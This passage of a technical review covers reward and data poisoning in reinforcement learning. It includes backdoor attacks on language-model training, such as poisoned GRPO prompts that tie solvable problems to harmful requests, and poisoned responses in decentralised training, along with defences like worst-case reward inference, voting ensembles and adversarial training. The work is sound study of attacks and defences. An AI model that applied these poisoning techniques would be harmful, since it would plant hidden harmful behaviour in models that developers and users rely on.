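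This suggests that clean preference training had suppressed the first backdoor without erasing it. More training may suppress it further. When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between fine-tuning and PPO, the poisoned reward model could no longer revive the backdoor, but a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO. In a separate test, two attackers used different triggers in different stages. When both appeared together, the later attacker's trigger had the stronger effect.

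### Attacks on training with verifiable rewards

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer or runs the code. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and each response receives an advantage of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

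If two of four responses are correct, their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training makes every token in the correct responses more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

#### Poisoned prompts

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attack on this kind of training. The attacker adds prompts to the training set but leaves the verifier untouched, so it still works as designed and checks only the answer to a problem. Each added prompt ties a checkable problem to a harmful request, so that a model that refuses usually gets no reward and one that complies and solves the problem gets full reward.

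The researchers added 200 such prompts, about 2% of the data, to training sets for mathematics, science and programming. They tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave harmful responses 69% of the time on average, compared with 15% for models trained on clean data. The paper's headline figure is an average rise of 73%, but the gap in its results is about 54 percentage points. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean ones and did equally well on the tasks.

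The trigger is a long set of instructions, and a comparison on three safety benchmarks suggests that the instructions themselves account for only a small part of its effect. Before the attack, adding the trigger raised the success rate of harmful requests on one 7-billion-parameter model from 2–23% to 18–31%. After the attack, the success rate with the trigger was 59–72%.

Two hundred poisoned prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes, so a developer can't count on a large dataset to dilute them. Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples for a similar effect on familiar kinds of request. On unfamiliar kinds, however, the backdoor from reinforcement learning succeeded 82% of the time and the one from fine-tuning at most 39%. In a model trained to reason at length, the attack succeeded slightly more often when the reasoning was longer.

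Like the PPO attack, this one works only if the model sometimes complies by chance, because training can reinforce only behavior that the model already produces. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that such a long trigger is easier to detect than a short phrase.

#### Poisoned responses

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, study GRPO in a decentralised setting, where participants who may not know each other write responses, share them and train on the pooled set. A dishonest participant can't change anyone's verifier but can submit responses that contain both a correct answer and unwanted content. GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole response, so the other models learn both.

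In the main experiments, one of the four participants was an attacker, who supplied a quarter of the responses. Within 40 rounds of training, the honest participants' models, which had 1.5 billion parameters, inserted a phrase chosen by the attacker into almost all their responses. In other tests, they made a particular arithmetic error about 90% of the time, imported a software library of the attacker's choice in over half their programs, or wrote responses more than twice as long as usual.

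These behaviours need no trigger, and most of them don't fit the definition of a forced policy, because the attacker never makes the target better than its rivals. The verifier gives a correct solution the same reward with or without the extra phrase, so the two policies tie and the margin is zero. The poisoned responses only push the learners towards one of several equally good policies, which is possible whenever the reward doesn't depend on part of what the model does.

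### Why "robust" training can still be poisoned

Two months after the attack by Guo and colleagues appeared, Sanderson and colleagues called GRPO "essentially robust" to poisoned preference data. The attackers in the two papers control different things, so the findings don't contradict each other.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What the attacker can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Some prompts and their preference labels | The training method and its settings |
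| Sanderson and colleagues | Some fine-tuning examples, some preference pairs, or both | The training method and the computers that run it |
| Guo and colleagues | Some prompts | The verifier |
| Blagoev and colleagues | Some of the responses that all participants learn from | The verifier and the other participants' models |

Training on a rule-based reward uses no preference labels, so an attacker has none to poison. But the developer still needs prompts, and Guo and colleagues attack through those. Sanderson and colleagues name decentralised training as an exception, which they exclude by assuming that one trusted party runs the training. The protection comes from the rule rather than from GRPO, since GRPO can also use a reward model fitted to poisoned preferences.

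### Full policies and looser goals

In SleeperNets, Q-Incept, Daze and the targeted version of TrojDRL, the attacker's goal amounts to a full target policy, although the attacker never has to specify its actions in ordinary states.

Each of the four language-model studies specifies a target behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request or including a certain phrase, rather than a full policy. Any response that shows the behaviour counts. These goals resemble the partial target policies for finite environments, except that a person or another program has to judge whether a response counts. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, inspected the responses by hand.

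Because the goals of these attacks are so loose, there is no margin to check or minimum amount of tampering to calculate. In the study by Guo and colleagues, 200 prompts were enough for models of up to 14 billion parameters, but a better attack might need fewer, and much larger models might need more.

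## How a learner can resist, and what that does to teaching

Many of the attacks in earlier sections change the rewards as little as possible. This leaves a pattern in the poisoned rewards, and a learner that recognises it can infer something about the original rewards. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) base a defence on this inference in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*.

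The learner is a planner that knows the transitions and the poisoned rewards R but not the original rewards R̄. It can identify the attacker's target policy because that policy is the best one under R. It assumes that the attacker made the smallest change to R̄, measured by the Euclidean norm, that puts the target ahead of every other policy by the margin ε.

### Working backwards from the poisoned rewards

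The learner first finds every reward function R′ that this attack would have turned into R. It then chooses the policy π that solves

maximise (the lowest score ρ(π, R′) over all such R′).

A simplified version of the paper's example has one state and three actions. A gives a reward of 10, B gives 9 and C gives 3. The attacker wants the agent to take C, with a margin of 1. The smallest successful change lowers A and B to 7 and raises C to 8. An undefended agent then always takes C and earns its true reward of 3.

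A defended agent sees rewards of 7 for A, 7 for B and 8 for C. A and B both trail C by exactly 1, so the attacker may have lowered either of them. The original rewards must have been 7 + x for A, 7 + y for B and 8 − x − y for C, for some unknown x and y that are at least zero. If the agent takes C more often than A, its true average reward could be arbitrarily low, because x could be large. The same is true of B and y. If the agent takes each action a third of the time, its true average is 7.33 whatever x and y are, which is the best it can guarantee.

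The agent could earn more by avoiding C and splitting its time between A and B. Its true average would then be 9.5, but it could be sure of only 7.

For a general environment, let ψ(s, a) be the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. Write ψ† for the target's shares and ψₙ for those of a neighbour n. The possible original rewards are

R′ = R + Σ αₙ · (ψₙ − ψ†), with every αₙ ≥ 0,

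where the sum runs over the neighbours that trail the target by exactly ε. Neighbours that trail by more did not limit the attacker's choice, so they drop out. Because each αₙ can be arbitrarily large, the learner has to solve

maximise Σ ψ(s, a) · R(s, a)

subject to Σ [ψₙ(s, a) − ψ†(s, a)] · ψ(s, a) ≥ 0, for each of those neighbours,

over all shares ψ that some policy can produce. This is a linear program, and the shares that solve it determine the defence policy. The policy's true score is always at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards, so the learner knows a minimum before it acts.

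On the four-state chain from the planning experiments, the original best policy has a true score of 0.34 and the target policy has a true score of −0.42. The defence policy scores 0.03 under both the true and the poisoned rewards. With 100 states, computing the defence takes about 1.8 seconds and computing the attack takes about 0.13 seconds.

The 2021 paper also compares the defended agent with an undefended one. If actions don't affect the next state, the defence removes up to about half of the loss in the worst case. In the example, the defended agent loses 2.67, within the bound of 3.67, while an undefended agent loses 7. In some other environments, the defended agent can do worse than the undefended one by any amount, because the attacker's target may happen to be very good under the original rewards.

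### What the learner has to know about the attacker

The learner rarely knows the attacker's margin, so it assumes an upper limit on it. If the smallest lead it observes is within that limit, it uses that lead as the margin and applies the defence. Otherwise it treats the rewards as genuine.

If there was an attack, setting the limit too high does no harm. In the example, a learner that allows for margins up to 2 still observes a lead of 1 and chooses the same policy as one that knew the margin. But if there was no attack, the same learner would see the true rewards of 10, 9 and 3, suspect that someone had promoted A, and split its time between A and B, earning 9.5 instead of 10.

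Setting the limit too low removes all protection. A learner that allows only for margins up to 0.5 concludes that a lead of 1 must be genuine, and always takes C. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a margin above the limit. If the limit is 2, a margin of 2.1 is enough, and it increases the size of the reward change only from about 6.2 to 7.1.

The defence also relies on exact ties. If the attacker lowers A by a further 0.1, only B trails C by exactly the smallest lead. The agent then splits its time between B and C and expects at least 7.5, but earns only 6. Banihashem and colleagues found a related weakness when they added random noise to the poisoned rewards, which hid some of the ties. The agent still scored higher with the defence than without it. Accepting approximate ties helped when there was noise, but lowered the score when there was none.

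In the final version by Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), the guarantee a learner can get depends on how the attacker measures the size of its changes. If the attacker minimises the largest single change, as in many attacks on planners, the learner can get no guarantee in some environments. If the learner knows only that the attacker minimises some other p-norm, it can still get a guarantee by never taking a target action, but finding the best guarantee is NP-hard.

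### Adjusting the defence over many rounds

When attacks repeat, a learner can find a suitable margin from experience. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies a game of T rounds. In each round, the environment sets new rewards, the attacker picks a margin and poisons them, and the learner picks an assumed margin and computes a defence policy. The learner then observes its policy's true score. The attacker has an unlimited budget and sees how the learner makes its choices.

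Their first method, Exp3-DARP, is more likely to choose assumed margins that have scored well. Compared with always using the best single assumed margin, it loses at most on the order of √(T · D · ln D) in total, where D is the number of margins to choose from. If the original rewards may change arbitrarily, no method can improve on √T, even one that sees all the true rewards after each round.

The second method, OMDUCB-DARP, requires that the original rewards come from a fixed distribution and that the learner see the true rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round. Its loss grows with log T against an attacker that uses a fixed margin, and with T^(1/4) or T^(1/3) against two kinds of attacker that adapt.

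Nika and colleagues prove that a learner that ignores the poisoned rewards and learns only from the true scores it receives can lose a fixed amount per round, because past scores may carry no information about the next round's rewards. A learner that uses the poisoned rewards but doesn't know which of two attack methods produced them can do equally badly.

In the nine-state navigation task, Exp3-DARP chose among 20 margins and settled much sooner than a learner that ignored the poisoned rewards and had to choose among 512 policies. The losses of an undefended learner and of one that always assumed a margin of 0.5 grew in proportion to time over 10,000 rounds. These losses are relative to the best fixed margin, so a learner with a small loss can still earn much less than it would without an attack.

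### Voting among separately trained policies

Another kind of defence limits how much data the attacker can change, without assuming anything about what the attacker wants. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies it to agents that learn from stored trajectories, which are records of whole runs. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups. The learner trains a separate policy on each group, and in every state the agent takes the action with the most votes.

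Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one group, so K such changes can switch at most K votes. Each switched vote reduces the leading action's lead by at most 2, so the agent's action stays the same if the lead is greater than 2K. If 35 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to continue, the lead is 20, and nine changes cannot stop the agent from braking. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, since it removes one and adds another.

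This certificate applies to a single state. A second certificate gives a lower bound on total reward by following every path the attacker could make the agent take. It assumes the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state.

Wu and colleagues also tested pooling votes over several recent steps. This helped in Freeway, a game where the right action often stays the same from one step to the next, but it usually didn't help in Breakout or a driving task. Freeway was also the easiest of the three to certify.

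The certificates protect the policy that the clean data would have produced, whether or not that policy is good. They also give no guarantee against an attacker who can edit all the data. In the earlier example of 50 recorded rewards, an attacker could lower one reward by 50 or all of them by 1. If the records come from different trajectories, voting protects against the single large edit but may not protect against many small ones.

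Park, Fazel and Dvijotham, in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, point out that most certificates assume an attacker changes the data before training starts, but someone who gives feedback during training can react to what the model learns. Attacks on stored data also remain a problem, and *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes current offline algorithms as fragile.

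### Training a learner against attackers

Some agents learn a new task without changing their weights. A decision-pretrained transformer, or DPT, is a neural network trained on many tasks to predict the best action from a history of actions and rewards. It adapts to a new task by using its own recent history, so false rewards can mislead it even after training.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) introduces AT-DPT, a method that trains such a model alongside its attackers. It uses 200 tasks with one attacker each. The attackers learn to lower the model's true reward, with a penalty for exceeding a budget, while the model learns to predict the best action from the poisoned history.

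In the main test, the agent chose among five actions with noisy rewards over 500 steps, and the attacker had a 40% chance of being able to alter each reward. The table shows how much total reward each learner lost compared with always taking the best action, so lower is better. Thompson sampling is a standard algorithm for such problems. The robust algorithm, crUCB, ignores each action's highest and lowest rewards.

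| Learner | Attacker trained against it | Random changes to rewards | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| crUCB (tuned) | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Trained attackers hurt AT-DPT's performance far less than that of the other learners, and this included attackers trained against a different learner. AT-DPT had no advantage when rewards were changed at random, so it seems to have learned to recognize deliberate attacks rather than to handle false rewards in general.

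An attacker that adapted to the agent's behaviour raised AT-DPT's loss to 88.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1 but raised the loss without an attack to 21.3. In a small grid task, AT-DPT collected 242 points under attack, compared with 144 for an ordinary DPT facing an attacker trained against it. Without an attack, AT-DPT collected 267 points and the ordinary DPT collected 307.

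AT-DPT needs the best action for every training example, which developers often don't have. Replacing 30% of these actions with the second-best one raised the loss in the main test from 24.2 to 41.2. The attackers tried only to reduce the agent's reward, so the results don't show how well AT-DPT resists an attacker with a target policy.

### An attack that hides the environment

If an attacker always relabels the states in the same way, a learner that knows the rule can reverse it. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, make the relabelling random. Before training, the attacker picks one permutation of the state labels and applies it to everything the agent observes. Three states have six possible permutations. If the six resulting environments were equally plausible beforehand, the observations don't help the agent tell which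 is real, even if it knows how the attack works.

The proof uses rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how much a distorted message can reveal. Let P be the chance that the learner's best guess about the true transitions is wrong, and c the least that it loses by using any policy other than the best one. Then

expected loss ≥ c · P.

With six equally likely environments and no information, P is 5/6. In an example with three states and two equally likely sets of transitions, the attacker showed the agent one of the two sets at random, regardless of which was real. The agent lost 44.3% of the value it could otherwise have achieved.

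The proof assumes a known, finite set of possible environments, each with a different best policy. It also assumes that the learner bases its policy only on the false transitions it observed. If the learner could keep learning from true observations after training, it could correct its mistake.

Rewards may be another weak point in the attack, although Lu and colleagues don't discuss this. In their relabelling experiment, rewards are between 1.0 and 1.3 in one state, 2.0 and 2.3 in another, and 3.0 and 3.3 in the third. A learner that knew this table and received true rewards could identify each state from its reward, so the attacker would have to disguise the rewards too.

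This attack lowers performance but doesn't let the attacker choose the learner's policy, because a learner that knows about the attack uses whichever policy works best on average across the possible environments. The result limits what any defence can achieve, but it doesn't show that an attacker can always impose a target policy.

### What the defences do to a teacher

The equivalence argument implies that a learner that sees only the altered rewards must treat a teacher and an attacker alike. None of these papers tests its defence on a well-meaning teacher, so the effects below are inferences from how the defences work.

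The worst-case defence undoes efficient teaching. Suppose the rewards of 10, 9 and 3 were a mistake, and a teacher who wants the agent to take C changes them to 7, 7 and 8. The defended agent takes C only a third of the time. Under the new rewards, it averages only 0.67 less per step than if it always took C, but this is a serious failure if C is the only safe action. The teacher can overcome the defence by widening the gap between C's reward and the others, but an attacker can overcome it the same way, with a change of the same size.

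Real payments can trigger the defence too. If a teacher pays the agent 8 each time it takes C, the true rewards become 10, 9 and 11. An agent that allows for margins up to 2 would split its time between A and C, missing half the payments and earning 10.5 per step instead of 11.

Nika and colleagues' online defence probably interferes less with teaching, because the learner also sees true scores. If those scores reflect what the teacher wants, a learner that follows the teacher's rewards will score well and gradually stop defending against them. But if the scores still come from the mistaken original rewards, the teacher will look like an attacker to the learner.

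Voting doesn't depend on whether the data look designed, but it blocks small corrections from anyone. In the braking example, a teacher with good reason to stop the agent from braking can't do so with nine new trajectories. A teacher or an attacker who can supply enough examples, spread over enough groups, can change the vote.

AT-DPT learns to choose the action that is best under the original rewards, even when a different action is best under the altered ones. It would therefore probably resist a teacher who used bonuses to promote a different action, especially if the bonuses resembled the attacks it was trained on. An intrinsically robust environment also hinders teachers, even if the learner has no defence, because forcing the target policy there takes a lot of manipulation.

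### What outside information could add

A learner could tell some teachers from attackers if it had information that the attacker couldn't alter. The papers on defences mention some of the possibilities below, but none tests whether these possibilities would let a learner accept teaching while resisting attacks.

Trusted samples are rewards or transitions that the learner knows to be genuine. In the three-action example, one trusted reading of C would show whether its reward is 8 or 3, which would distinguish a real incentive from a false reading. It would not reveal a bribe, because a bribe is also a real payment. If the sample came from the old reward function, it would make a teacher's correction of a mistaken reward look false. Trusted transitions could defeat random relabelling by showing which label belongs to which state. Banihashem and colleagues suggest a weaker version of this idea,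 in which the learner uses prior knowledge to rule out implausible original rewards.

If the learner can identify the teacher, it can accept the teacher's rewards and apply its defence only to rewards from other sources. A shopping platform, for example, could exempt its developers' corrections while still applying the defence to customers' clicks. This only works if attackers can't impersonate the teacher.

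Digital signatures would make such impersonation harder. The teacher would sign each reward with a secret key, and the learner would reject any reward altered in transit. The signature would also have to cover the state, action and time to prevent an attacker from reusing an old reward. This would stop the poachers who falsify a patrol drone's feedback, provided they can't tamper with the sensors or steal the key. It would not stop a dishonest seller whose fake purchases reach the platform through ordinary customer accounts, or a simulator's maker who signs false rewards with a valid key.
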